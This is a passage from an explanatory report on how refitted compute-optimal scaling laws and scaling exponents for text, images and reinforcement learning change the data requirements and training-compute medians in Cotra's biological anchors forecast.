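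The correction grows with model size. For a trillion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded constants imply about 109 trillion tokens, while Besiroglu and colleagues' imply about 16 trillion, which is close to the training-curve figure of 21 trillion. The original formula therefore overestimates the data needed for a model of that size by a factor of about five to seven.

The fixed-budget method is also biased. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that the valleys are not true parabolas, so a fitted parabola puts the lowest point slightly to one side whenever m and n differ. The error is only a few per cent on noise-free data generated from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, but it becomes serious when researchers sample the valley off-centre or stop where it is nearly flat. Czech and colleagues found that, on published runs for Llama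 3, Meta's 2024 model family, the method overstates the best token count by about 60% compared with a direct fit of the formula. Once they removed the off-centre and flat valleys, the two methods nearly agreed.

That 60% error wastes only 6.5% of the compute budget, or about $1.4 million for the largest Llama 3 model. The curve is nearly flat around the optimum, so a developer loses little by missing it, but the flatness also makes the exact ratio hard to measure.

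Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, asked whether Hoffmann and colleagues had counted their parameters correctly. The sizes Hoffmann and colleagues listed for their 50 models all differ from a standard calculation based on the listed architectures, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the scaling formula with the listed sizes, with the standard calculation, and with another calculation that reproduces most of the listed sizes. Each time, the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter, falling by 0.6 to 1.2 tokens per parameter for every tenfold increase in compute.

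Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the model sizes. Multiplying every size by the same factor shifts the ratio of training tokens to parameters but leaves it constant across scales. Adding a fixed number of parameters to every model, or exaggerating large models relative to small ones, makes the ratio rise or fall with compute, which is the kind of error that misled Kaplan and colleagues. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can keep relying on the law. However, their check reuses the runs that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, so it shows that the analysis is robust but adds no new evidence about language models.

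### Does the ratio stay constant at larger scales?

There is less new evidence than the number of published scaling laws suggests. Once 20 tokens per parameter had become the norm, many researchers trained all their models at one or a few fixed ratios and fitted laws to the results. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show why this doesn't work. If every model gets 20 tokens per parameter, size and data always rise together, and because the exponents m and n are nearly equal, the fit cannot separate their effects on the loss. Very different constants then match the training runs equally well but predict different losses for other runs.

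Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 small models on five collections of text. Laws fitted to varied ratios predicted unseen models better than laws fitted along fixed ratios in 97.3% of comparisons. They also applied a test for adequate variety to 24 published studies, and 13 failed. Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments passed comfortably, with ratios from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter. (Kricheli and colleagues' own models had at most 77 million parameters, so the experiment supports the statistical argument better than it supports any claim about large models.)

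A more basic objection concerns the formula itself. By adding a penalty for size to a penalty for data, Hoffmann and colleagues assume that the benefit of more parameters does not depend on how much data the model sees. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on 404 published training runs known as the Farseer grid and 134 runs of their own at Meta. They found that raising size and data together lowers the loss by more than the separate effects predict. Their alternative raises the sum of the two penalties to a power k:

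Loss = (A / P^m + B / D^n)^k + E

The new formula is the same as Hoffmann and colleagues' when k is 1. On the two grids, the best k was between 0.31 and 0.45, and errors on runs beyond the fitted range of size or data fell by at least half. On Hoffmann and colleagues' original measurements, the best k was much closer to 1, and the new formula did no better than the old one.

The change to k does not alter the rule for the best split, so tokens still grow as P^(m/n). The fitted values of m and n do change, and their ratio shifts in opposite directions on the two grids. On the Farseer grid the best number of tokens per parameter falls as compute grows, with m/n at about 0.8. On Meta's own grid it rises, with m/n at about 1.16. Videau and colleagues conclude that whether it rises or falls depends on the data and the architecture.

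The quality of the training text may also affect how parameters should scale. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found that parameters should grow as compute^0.58 on OpenWebText2, faster than on its main dataset, and attributed the difference to the cleaner text. Porian and colleagues got an exponent of 0.52 on the same dataset and suspect that DeepSeek's runs had repeated some of the text. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about training, evaluation and curve fitting can change a study's conclusions, and that many papers do not report enough detail for others to check them.

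The table converts the main estimates into the data exponent that Cotra's formula uses.

| Estimate | Parameters grow as compute to the power | Implied data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, compute-optimal training | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, training curves | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fixed budgets | 0.49 | 1.04 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, formula as published | 0.46 | 1.19 |
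| Besiroglu and colleagues, formula refitted | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Porian and colleagues, RefinedWeb | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| Porian and colleagues, OpenWebText2 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Czech and colleagues, formula fitted to Llama 3 runs | 0.49 | 1.03 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer grid | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Videau and colleagues, Meta grid | 0.46 | 1.16 |

Within the range that researchers have measured, an exponent close to 1 is well supported, and 0.37 is not plausible. The law is less secure when extrapolated to much larger models. A model with 3e14 parameters is more than four orders of magnitude larger than the largest in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments. Extrapolating that far with an exponent of 1.16 instead of 0.8 changes the number of tokens by a factor of about 35. The Farseer result happens to match Cotra's original value.

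### What developers do in practice

Compute-optimal training does not account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which is proportional to the number of parameters. A developer who expects many users therefore has a reason to train a smaller model for longer.

Besiroglu and colleagues' constants imply that a model half the size of Chinchilla, with 35 billion parameters, could reach the same loss by training on about 3.6 trillion tokens (about 100 per parameter) instead of 1.4 trillion. Training would take 30% more compute, but the model would then use half as much compute for each token it read or wrote. The saving would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. Shrinking the model further makes the trade-off worse. A model a third of Chinchilla's size would need about 2.3 times Chinchilla's training compute to match its loss.

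Overtraining means training a model on more data than is compute-optimal for its size, and the term does not imply that the model is defective. Porian and colleagues describe it as increasingly common for medium-sized models and give Meta's early Llama models and Mistral 7B as examples. According to Czech and colleagues, developers usually overtrain small and medium production models on purpose, but often train the largest model in a family near the compute-optimal point.

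Llama 3 405B, the largest model of its family, is an example of the latter. Czech and colleagues put its training compute at 3.8e25 FLOP, which for 405 billion parameters implies about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter. Meta chose this split with the fixed-budget method, although the ratio looks like mild overtraining. If the method overstated the best token count by 60%, the compute-optimal model for that budget would have had about 650 billion parameters and 15 tokens per parameter. Czech and colleagues describe Llama 3 405B as still one of the most compute-intensive open models as of early 2026.

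Many large open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) now use a design called mixture of experts. Parts of the network consist of many parallel blocks, or experts, and the model sends each token through only a few of them. Most of the parameters are therefore unused for any given token, so the model can be very large without a matching rise in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues studied only ordinary, dense models. They noted that earlier work on mixtures of experts might have underestimated the benefits because it had held the number of training tokens fixed, as Kaplan and colleagues had.

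"Tokens per parameter" has two meanings for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Moonshot AI reports training it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which is about 15 per parameter or 480 per active parameter. GLM-4.5, which Zhipu AI released the same month, has 355 billion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Zhipu AI reports 23 trillion training tokens, or about 65 per parameter and 720 per active parameter. Kimi K2 is slightly undertrained for its total size but trained far past the compute-optimal point for its active size.

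Nobody has settled which parameter count belongs in the scaling law. Czech and colleagues cite a fit for a multimodal mixture-of-experts model, and its constants imply a data exponent of only about 0.5, but the low value could come from the mix of media as easily as from the mixture-of-experts design.

The design also weakens the link between a model's size and the compute needed to run it, on which Cotra's parameter estimate depends. Kimi K2 performs about 0.06 FLOP per total parameter in each forward pass, well below her minimum of 1, assuming two FLOP for each active parameter. Training it on 15.5 trillion tokens would have taken about 3e24 FLOP, roughly a fortieth of the figure in Hoffmann and colleagues' table for a dense model with a trillion parameters.

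## The neural network anchors recomputed with the new law

Putting the compute-optimal law into the biological anchors formula changes only the data term, from K × P^0.8 to 21.2 × P. P stays at 3e14 because Cotra derives the parameter count from the brain. F stays at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, and H keeps its three ranges. The coefficient comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who give 21.2 trillion tokens for a dense model with a trillion parameters. With an exponent of 1, the same ratio holds at every size. A brain-sized model then needs about 6.4e15 data points, between 10 and 400 times the old requirement, depending on which value of K the new law replaces.

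### How many tokens a brain-sized model needs

GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, is a convenient starting point for comparing the exponents. A model with 3e14 parameters is about 1,700 times larger.

| Rule | Calculation | Tokens for 3e14 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent 0.37, from GPT-3 | 3e11 × 1,700^0.37 | 5e12 |
| Exponent 0.8, from GPT-3 | 3e11 × 1,700^0.8 | 1e14 |
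| Exponent 1, from GPT-3 | 3e11 × 1,700 | 5e14 |
| Compute-optimal law | 21.2 × 3e14 | 6e15 |

Replacing the exponent of 0.8 with the compute-optimal law multiplies the data by 55, or 1.7 orders of magnitude. Raising the exponent to 1 accounts for only a factor of 4.4. The remaining factor of 12 comes from raising the ratio of tokens to parameters. GPT-3 trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, a twelfth of the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, and scaling its dataset in proportion to model size leaves that ratio unchanged.

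The figure of 6.4e15 tokens is a long extrapolation. The last row of Hoffmann and colleagues' table, 216 trillion tokens for 10 trillion parameters, is already for a model about 600 times larger than the largest in the runs behind the law, and the brain-sized model is another 30 times larger. But uncertainty about the exponent changes the figure by only about half an OOM in either direction. Videau and colleagues' two sets of training runs gave data exponents of 0.80 and 1.16, close to the extremes of the recent estimates. Starting from 21.2 trillion tokens at a trillion parameters, those exponents give 2e15 and 1.6e16 tokens for the brain-sized model.

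### Finnveden's rerun

Finnveden put the new law into his Guesstimate copy of the neural network anchor in 2022 and reported the result in the discussion under *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*. He moved the mean of α from 0.8 to 1 and halved its standard deviation to 0.1, partly because 1 is a more natural value. He also raised the median data requirement for a trillion-parameter model from about 160 billion data points (10^11.2) to 21.2 trillion. The median training compute rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, the 5th percentile by about 2, and the 95th by about 3.5.

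The change in the median is easy to reproduce:

Coefficient: log(21.2e12) − 11.2 = 13.3 − 11.2 = 2.1 OOM

Exponent: (1 − 0.8) × log(3e14 / 1e12) = 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 OOM

The sum is 2.6 orders of magnitude, which matches the simulation to within rounding. About four fifths of the rise comes from the higher data requirement at a trillion parameters, and a fifth from the steeper slope beyond that.

The top of the distribution probably rose more than the bottom because errors in the brain estimate now have a larger effect. F and P increase together in Cotra's model, so training compute used to grow as F^1.8 and now grows as F^2. Simulated cases with a very large brain estimate therefore rise more than the median case, and cases with a small one rise less. The narrower distribution for α only partly offsets this.

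Later measurements support Finnveden's exponent. The estimates since Kaplan and colleagues' work range from 0.80 to 1.19, all within two of Finnveden's standard deviations of 1.

Finnveden's old median for the coefficient was low for language even by Kaplan and colleagues' rule for avoiding overfitting, which gives 1.4 OOM more data at a trillion parameters. That gap accounts for 1.4 of the 2.1 OOM he attributes to the coefficient, and only the remaining 0.7 separates Kaplan and colleagues' rule from Hoffmann and colleagues' recommendation. If he meant the old median to cover every kind of task, though, the rerun replaces a guess about tasks in general with a measurement from text, and some of the 2.5 OOM comes from that substitution.

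### The rise depends on the old coefficient

With the K of 1,700 from Cotra's video game example, a brain-sized model needed 6.5e14 data points under the old law. Under the new law it needs 6.4e15, which is 9.8 times as many, or about 1 OOM more.

The two rules give the same answer at 3.3 billion parameters, where 1,700 × P^0.8 equals 21.2 × P. Below that size, the compute-optimal law requires slightly less data than the old formula did. The whole tenfold difference at 3e14 parameters builds up over the intervening factor of 90,000 in size:

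(3e14 / 3.3e9)^0.2 = 90,000^0.2 ≈ 10

Jacob Hilton reached a similar number from the exponent alone. In a comment on nostalgebraist's *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a forum post announcing the DeepMind result, he wrote that if transformative models were 100,000 times larger than current ones, they would need ten times more compute than the biological anchors report had estimated. His reasoning is the same as in the line above, since 100,000^0.2 is 10. The factor depends on the size of a "current" model. GPT-3 was only about 1,700 times smaller than the brain-sized model, which gives a factor of 4.4. Hilton's factor of ten fits the report if the comparison starts at about 3 billion parameters, roughly the scale at which Kaplan and colleagues took their measurements and at which the two laws agree.

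How the rise divides between coefficient and exponent also depends on the model size at which the comparison starts. If K is taken literally as the requirement of a one-parameter model, it falls from 1,700 to 21 under the new law, a drop of 1.9 OOM, while the steeper exponent adds 2.9 OOM between one parameter and 3e14. Finnveden's split, with 2.1 OOM from the coefficient and 0.5 from the exponent, holds only for a comparison that starts at a trillion parameters. For a given old K, the total is the same whatever the starting point.

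| Old K | Where the value comes from | Old requirement for 3e14 parameters | Rise under the new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Finnveden's old median | 1.5e13 | 2.6 OOM |
| 250 | Implied by Cotra's medium-horizon median | 9.5e13 | 1.8 OOM |
| 1,700 | Cotra's video game example | 6.5e14 | 1.0 OOM |

The middle row is the best guide to the published forecast because it starts from Cotra's published median. The last row is the best guide to how much DeepMind's finding changed the estimates for language, because a K of 1,700 matches what Kaplan and colleagues measured at a billion parameters.

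Later in the same discussion, nostalgebraist recalled that the report's distribution for data scaling was broad, with substantial probability on exponents of 1 and above, and concluded that the news mattered less than it had first seemed. The new values are within the range of the old distributions. An exponent of 1 is one standard deviation above Cotra's mean, and 21.2 trillion data points is 1.4 standard deviations above Finnveden's old median. A forecaster who accepts the new law still has to move the centre of the distribution, although the size of the move should not be a shock given how broad the distribution was.

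### The shifted medians

Calculating the new medians doesn't require choosing an old K. For the medium horizon, F × H × 21.2P is 1e16 × 3.2e4 × 6.4e15, or about 2e36 FLOP. The table compares these results with Cotra's published medians and with the same medians raised by Finnveden's 2.5 OOM. The figures in the last two columns were calculated for this report, and neither Cotra nor Finnveden published them.

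| Anchor | Cotra's median (FLOP) | Raised by Finnveden's shift | Calculated as F × H × 21.2P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e31 | 3e33 | 2e33 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | 1e37 | 2e36 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e38 | 3e40 | 2e39 |
| Genome | 3e33 | 1e35 | 3e34 |

The genome anchor shifts by 1.5 orders of magnitude instead of 2.5 because of its smaller parameter count. The calculated medians for the three neural network anchors are exactly a factor of a thousand apart, like the horizons. The medians rise by uneven amounts only because the published figures are rounded.

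The new scaling law moves the long-horizon anchor close to the evolution anchor, whose median of 1e41 FLOP does not depend on the law. Finnveden's shift reduces the gap between them from a factor of 1,000 to about 3. Cotra says explicitly that her case for long horizons does not imply that training would take as much computation as natural selection did, but after the shift much of the long-horizon distribution lies above the evolution median. The calculated figure of 2e39 leaves a larger gap, about a factor of 50. A forecaster who considers evolution's computation a generous upper bound would have reason to cut off the top of the new distribution.

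### The genome anchor

The genome anchor has 7.5e8 parameters, so the new law requires about 1.6e10 data points. With a K of 1,700 and an exponent of 0.8, the earlier law gave 2.1e10, so the new law lowers that estimate by about a quarter.

With Finnveden's coefficient, the anchor still rises, by a net 1.5 OOM. The coefficient adds the same 2.1 OOM as before, but the steeper exponent now subtracts 0.6 OOM because the genome-sized model is about 1,300 times smaller than a trillion parameters.

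Cotra's published median of 3e33 implies a K of about 140. She assumes a horizon of between one and 32 years for this anchor. Dividing the median by F and a typical horizon of 5.5 years leaves about 1.7e9 data points, or 2.3 per parameter. The new law requires 21 per parameter, which makes the estimate nine times larger. Most of that increase arises because the published median implies less data per parameter than either Kaplan's or Hoffmann's team measured. The disagreement between the two teams accounts for little of it, since they found similar data requirements at about a billion parameters.

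The same ratio weakens one of Cotra's arguments against the anchor. Mice have about as many base pairs in their genome as humans do. If a model with that many parameters could learn unfamiliar video games as fast as a person, she estimates that training it would have cost about $2.25 million, assuming one hour-long data point per parameter. Nobody had built such a system despite various attempts, and she counted this as substantial evidence against the genome anchor. With 21 data points per parameter, the cost rises to about $50 million, which makes it less surprising that nobody had succeeded. Her estimate of $200 million for an ordinary network doesn't change, because that network has 3 billion parameters, almost exactly the size at which the old and new rules agree.

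### A token is much shorter than a horizon

All of these figures treat one token as one of Cotra's data points, but the two are very different in length. Hoffmann and colleagues counted tokens of text, while each data point in Cotra's formula lasts H subjective seconds. Using the tokens-per-parameter ratio in her formula with a nine-hour horizon assumes that a model needs 21 nine-hour experiences per parameter, which nobody has measured.

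For this reason, comparisons of dataset size usually stay within one kind of data. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), which draws on Epoch AI's records, counts images for vision, words for language and timesteps for games. It notes that systems are directly comparable only within the same domain.

Cotra equates GPT-3's 300 billion tokens with about 3,000 years of human reading, or about three tokens per subjective second. The shortest horizon in her range, one second, is therefore about three tokens long. The short-horizon median of 32 seconds is about 100 tokens, the medium-horizon median is about 100,000, and the long-horizon median of one year is about 100 million.

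Reading 6.4e15 tokens at human speed would take 64 million years. If each data point instead lasts nine hours, the total is 6 trillion years of experience. For comparison, Cotra gives AlphaStar's training as 400,000 years of StarCraft and that of OpenAI's Dota program as 7,000 years of play.

If the brain-sized model is a dense language model that learns only by predicting tokens, its training compute follows directly from the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

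6 × 3e14 × 6.4e15 ≈ 1.1e31 FLOP

Cotra's formula gives nearly the same answer, 2e31, if H is a third of a second. The agreement is a useful check on F, since the brain estimate and the count of operations in a dense network differ by less than a factor of two. Part of the agreement is luck, though, because the formula has no separate term for the backward pass.

The result matches the short-horizon median that Cotra published before the new law existed, so someone who interprets the short-horizon anchor as a very large language model has no reason to raise it to 2e33. The match is a coincidence, because her published figure combined a horizon 100 times longer than a token with a data requirement about 200 times smaller than the new law's, and for language these differences largely cancel. On the same dense, token-by-token basis, the old formula with a K of 1,700 would have given 1.2e30, so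 this model still needs ten times as much training compute under the new law. The unit problem affects the level of the estimate much more than the size of the increase.

The medium and long horizons are harder to reinterpret in this way. Cotra included them because some abilities may need feedback that arrives only after hours or years. Each long experience might then give the model about as much usable feedback as a single prediction does, so the model could need 21 of them per parameter, though that would be an extravagant requirement. The main objection is that a long experience also contains many short predictions, and a model can learn most of what it needs from those.

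Cotra considered several ways in which short and long horizons might combine. On one view, nearly all the training computation goes into learning to predict, and other abilities transfer from it. On another, perhaps 1% or 10% of the data has to consist of long experiences, which account for most of the computation. She also modelled a steady decline, in which a fraction q of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder to the next, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is about 4.4 years when q is 0.2 and 15 minutes when q is 0.8.

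With 6.4e15 data points, a tiny share of long ones is enough to account for most of the training compute. Nine-hour experiences take more compute than all the tokens once they make up more than about one data point in 100,000. For year-long experiences, the threshold is one in 100 million. If 1% of the data points last nine hours and the rest are tokens, the average horizon is about five minutes and the total is 2e34 FLOP. This is a hundredth of the calculated medium-horizon median but about a thousand times the compute for the tokens.

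Cotra prefers to interpret the genome anchor as an estimate of this share. Under the new law, the genome-sized requirement is 1.6e10 long experiences, about one in 400,000 of the brain-sized model's 6.4e15 data points. These experiences would still account for almost all of the training compute, at 3e34 FLOP against roughly 1e31 for the tokens. A better scaling law for text doesn't help determine how many long experiences a model needs, and that number affects the forecast far more than the change from the old law to the new one.

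### Sparse models

Cotra derives her parameter count from a fixed ratio between P and running compute, but she noted that mixture-of-experts models, such as the early example GShard, break this ratio.

The ratio matters more under the new law, because data now grows in full proportion to whichever parameter count belongs in it. Take a model that uses one thirtieth of its parameters for each token, roughly the proportion in Kimi K2. Its designers could match the brain-sized model's running compute, in which case it has 3e14 active parameters and 9e15 in total. They could also match only its parameter count, in which case it has 3e14 in total and 1e13 active. Training on text alone would then take the following amounts of compute, in FLOP:

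| What the sparse model matches | Data set by active parameters | Data set by all parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Running compute | 1e31 | 3e32 |
| Parameter count | 1e28 | 4e29 |

These four figures are calculated from the 21.2 ratio and span more than 4 OOM, while the new law raises the neural network anchors by 1 to 2.6 OOM. Cotra's method points to the first row, since she starts from the brain's computing speed and derives the parameter count from it. However, her figure of 3e14 is also close to the brain's number of synapses, so a forecaster who thinks synapses matter as parameters could defend the second row. This choice did not arise in the biological anchors forecast, because computing speed and parameter count rise and fall together in dense models.

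### Is there enough text?

A dataset of 6.4e15 tokens is far larger than any that developers use. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), training sets typically contain between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens, and Common Crawl, the web archive most of them draw on, probably contains more than 100 trillion. At about four bytes per token, the conversion used in *The Life of a Token* (2026), the brain-sized model would need 25 petabytes of cleaned text.

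The supply of public text is much smaller than that. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate the stock at about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality. Epoch AI's summary of the paper gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The brain-sized model would need about 21 times the central estimate and six times the top of the range. The estimate already allows for training on the same text more than once, so repetition cannot close the gap.

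The old rules did not run into this limit. Finnveden's old median implied 15 trillion tokens for a brain-sized model, about as many as Moonshot AI used to train Kimi K2. Scaling up from GPT-3 with an exponent of 0.8 gave about 120 trillion, less than half the central estimate of 300 trillion for the stock. Even 1,700 × P^0.8 gave 650 trillion, which was inside the confidence interval. At 21.2 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough to train a dense model with about 14 trillion parameters, which would take about 2.5e28 FLOP. Villalobos and colleagues expect language models to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continue, or earlier if developers overtrain heavily.

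Private text would not make up the shortfall. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024), a blogger's estimate, puts all stored email at about 1,200 trillion tokens and all stored instant messages at 650 trillion. Adding both to the top of the range for public text gives 2,850 trillion, less than half the requirement, and no developer has lawful access to most of it. By the same blog's estimate, people produce about 150 trillion tokens a day in all forms of communication. At that rate, the brain-sized model would need about six weeks of everything people say and write, most of which nobody records.

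A developer could build the model anyway and train it on the 300 trillion tokens that exist. This would give it one token per parameter, the same ratio as Gopher, and take about 5e29 FLOP, 21 times less than compute-optimal training. The model would be badly undertrained by Hoffmann and colleagues' standard. The anchors do not determine whether it would still be transformative, because Cotra never specified a loss that the model has to reach.

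The shortage of text affects the short-horizon anchor most. For longer horizons, Cotra imagines training many copies of a model that compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds, over episodes lasting several subjective years. The simulations would have to run much faster than real time, and people could supply only a tiny part of the data. Developers can generate as much simulated experience as they can pay for, so it isn't limited by the stock of human writing. However, a law fitted to text may not describe how much simulated experience a model needs.

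## Scaling exponents for images, games and reinforcement learning

Cotra's formula applies one data exponent, α, to whatever task a transformative model trains on. The Kaplan laws and the compute-optimal law come from models that predict text. However, Cotra puts most of the weight in her neural network anchors on horizons of hours to years, where a model would learn from the consequences of its actions. Researchers have measured how models scale on images, video, mathematics, games and simulated robots. Their results imply values of α from about 0.25 to 1.5, and differences in method probably account for much of that spread.

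### Images, video and mathematics

OpenAI published the first broad comparison in October 2020, three months after the date on Cotra's draft. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained transformers on about 100 million web images, shrunk to between 8×8 and 32×32 pixels, which the models predicted one colour value at a time. They also used larger images compressed into codes, about 100 hours of video, pairs of images and captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems. They thanked Cotra, among others, for discussions and feedback.

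In every domain, the best model size grew as a power of the available compute. As with the language results, each model-size exponent implies a data exponent.

| Domain | Best model size grows as compute to the power | Implied data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Language (from the Kaplan laws) | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Images, 8×8 pixels | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Images, 16×16 pixels | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | 0.65 | 0.54 |
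| Images, 64×64 pixels as 256 codes | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Images, 64×64 pixels as 1,024 codes | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Images from captions | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Captions from images | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Video | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Mathematics | 0.69 | 0.45 |

Henighan and colleagues had not expected the exponents to agree so closely. They considered 0.4 a reasonable median for the data exponent and two thirds an upper limit. At face value, their results support Cotra's use of a single α but suggest that her value of 0.8 was about twice as high as it should have been.

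The agreement is less impressive because the same method produced all the numbers. Henighan and colleagues left the embedding layers out of the parameter count and read the loss at different points along each training run, as Kaplan and colleagues had. They skipped the batch-size correction that had lowered the language exponent from 0.88 to 0.73, because it would have required extra experiments in each domain and they expected the effect to be small for large models. If the correction were as large as it was for language, a typical exponent of 0.70 would fall to 0.55, and the data exponent would rise from 0.43 to 0.82.

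Not every flaw in the language measurements carries over to images. Porian and colleagues traced the largest part of the language error to the compute of the last layer, whose size depends on the vocabulary. A language model predicts one of tens of thousands of tokens, while Henighan and colleagues' pixel models predicted one of 256 colour values, so their last layer was far smaller. Careful measurement would probably raise the data exponents for images, but the language results are a poor guide to how much.

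The image results also look noisy. The images at all three resolutions came from the same collection of photographs, yet as the resolution increases, the compute exponent rises from 0.64 to 0.75 and then falls to 0.65.

Henighan and colleagues themselves doubted that the pattern would last. On small images, they found the same contradiction between the compute law and the data law that Kaplan and colleagues had found for text. Changing the exponent for model size by only 5% greatly shifts the point where the two laws cross. They suggested that one pass through the data leaves small models short of the loss they could reach, and that larger models learn more from each pass until a second one would add nothing. After that, overfitting would determine how data has to grow with model size. Cotra's 0.8 probably rests on similar reasoning. They also cautioned that they had not yet trained a model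 on far fewer tokens than it had parameters, which an exponent of 0.4 eventually requires.

Later image work does not always settle the data exponent. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) describes 12 image-generating models, from 18 million to 2 billion parameters, trained on 1.28 million labelled photographs. It gives scaling laws that relate loss to model size and to the least compute needed to reach that loss. Those laws predict how much a larger model or budget helps, but a data exponent also requires knowing which model size is best at each budget. The multimodal mixture-of-experts fit that Czech and colleagues cite gives only the ambiguous exponent of about 0.5.

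### Games and trial-and-error learning

Reinforcement learning is closer to what Cotra had in mind for her longer horizons, but its scaling laws are harder to fit because a program's score may not improve smoothly. In StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter, a player earns one point for each enemy destroyed and ten for reaching the end of the level. A program needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points but little more to average 15 or 20, so its score can jump without a matching jump in what it has learned.

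*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) measures performance in compute instead of score. A trained model's "intrinsic performance" is the least compute needed to train a model of any size in the same family to the same average score. If the least compute needed to average 12 points in StarPilot is 1e15 FLOP, every model in the family that averages 12 has an intrinsic performance of 1e15, however much compute its own training took.

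With this definition, performance along the most efficient path is a power law in compute automatically, so the researchers can study how to split the compute. The cost is that the method cannot predict what score a larger run would reach. They found that intrinsic performance, I, fits a formula much like the ones for text, where P is the number of parameters, E is the number of steps of play, and the other letters are fitted constants:

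I^-b = (P0 / P)^m + (E0 / E)^n

As in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, one term is the penalty for a small model and the other the penalty for too little experience. The data exponent is m/n.

Hilton and colleagues ran experiments in three settings. The first was Procgen, a set of simple video games with computer-generated levels. They used three of its games, CoinRun, StarPilot and FruitBot, each in an easy and a hard mode. Each Procgen run lasted 200 million steps, and the networks varied in either width or depth. The second setting was a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, with runs of up to 82.6 billion steps. The third was a toy task in which the program identified a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection and earned a point if it was right.

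| Setting | Best model size grows as compute to the power | Implied data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, easy and hard, varying width | 0.46, 0.43 | 1.17, 1.32 |
| StarPilot, easy and hard, varying width | 0.65, 0.54 | 0.53, 0.85 |
| FruitBot, easy and hard, varying width | 0.40, 0.42 | 1.50, 1.38 |
| All three Procgen games, varying depth | 0.50 to 0.63 | 0.58 to 1.00 |
| Dota 2 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
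| MNIST digits | 0.66 to 0.80 | 0.25 to 0.53 |

The exponents depended mainly on the setting, probably because the experiments within each setting shared many details of the training set-up. Difficulty had no obvious effect, and the easy and hard modes of a Procgen game tended to have exponents closer to each other than to those of other games.

Hilton and colleagues caution against relying on the precise values. To save compute, they took results from different points of one long run, as Kaplan and colleagues had. Learning curves in reinforcement learning also vary a lot from run to run, and the Dota 2 results came from only one random seed. At the longest MNIST horizons, the larger models never trained long enough to reach the efficient range, so the exponents there are partly extrapolated.

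Their estimates of the data exponent depend on the method. A CoinRun level ends in success or failure, so they could also measure performance by the ratio of failures to successes. Fitting the same formula to that ratio, without the earliest part of training, lowered the data exponent from 1.17 to 0.89 in easy mode and from 1.32 to 1.07 in hard mode. They raise the possibility that careful enough measurement would give compute^0.5 in every domain, which means a data exponent of 1, but call their own results inconclusive.

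### What the game results mean for the anchors

Hilton and colleagues devoted a section of their paper to Cotra's framework. They note that the exponents for reinforcement learning fall in a similar range to those for text and images. This is reassuring about the form of Cotra's formula, but the models are so small that exponents of 0.4 to 0.8 for model size leave extrapolations to much larger models very uncertain.

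The Dota 2 results of Hilton and colleagues illustrate the problem. The largest model that used compute efficiently in their tests had about 2 million parameters, and the brain-sized model has 3e14. Extending their fitted law that far gives about 1.5e29 FLOP. Starting from the same 2-million-parameter model and increasing data in proportion to parameters gives about 6e34 FLOP. The choice of exponent alone changes the estimate by 5.6 orders of magnitude, more than twice the largest increase that the compute-optimal law causes in the neural network anchors. Neither total is a serious forecast, but the gap shows why they call the framework particularly sensitive to this exponent.

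The data coefficient varied even more clearly. The exponents for Dota 2 and for the simplest version of the MNIST task are almost the same, but a model of a given size has to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 for that size to be efficient. In Henighan and colleagues' results, the difference between 32×32 images and text is a factor of about 20. Apart from the MNIST task, the best model for a given budget was consistently smaller in reinforcement learning than in text or image prediction, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. A developer choosing K for an unfamiliar task therefore cannot use the value for text with much confidence.

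Some of the variation may come from measuring model size in parameters when computation matters more. Changing the depth of a Procgen network seemed to give very different optimal sizes from changing its width, but the results came much closer together when Hilton and colleagues measured size in FLOP per forward pass. They suggest using that measure for mixture-of-experts models too. If they are right, a sparse brain-sized model needs data in proportion to its active parameters rather than its total parameters, and so needs less data.

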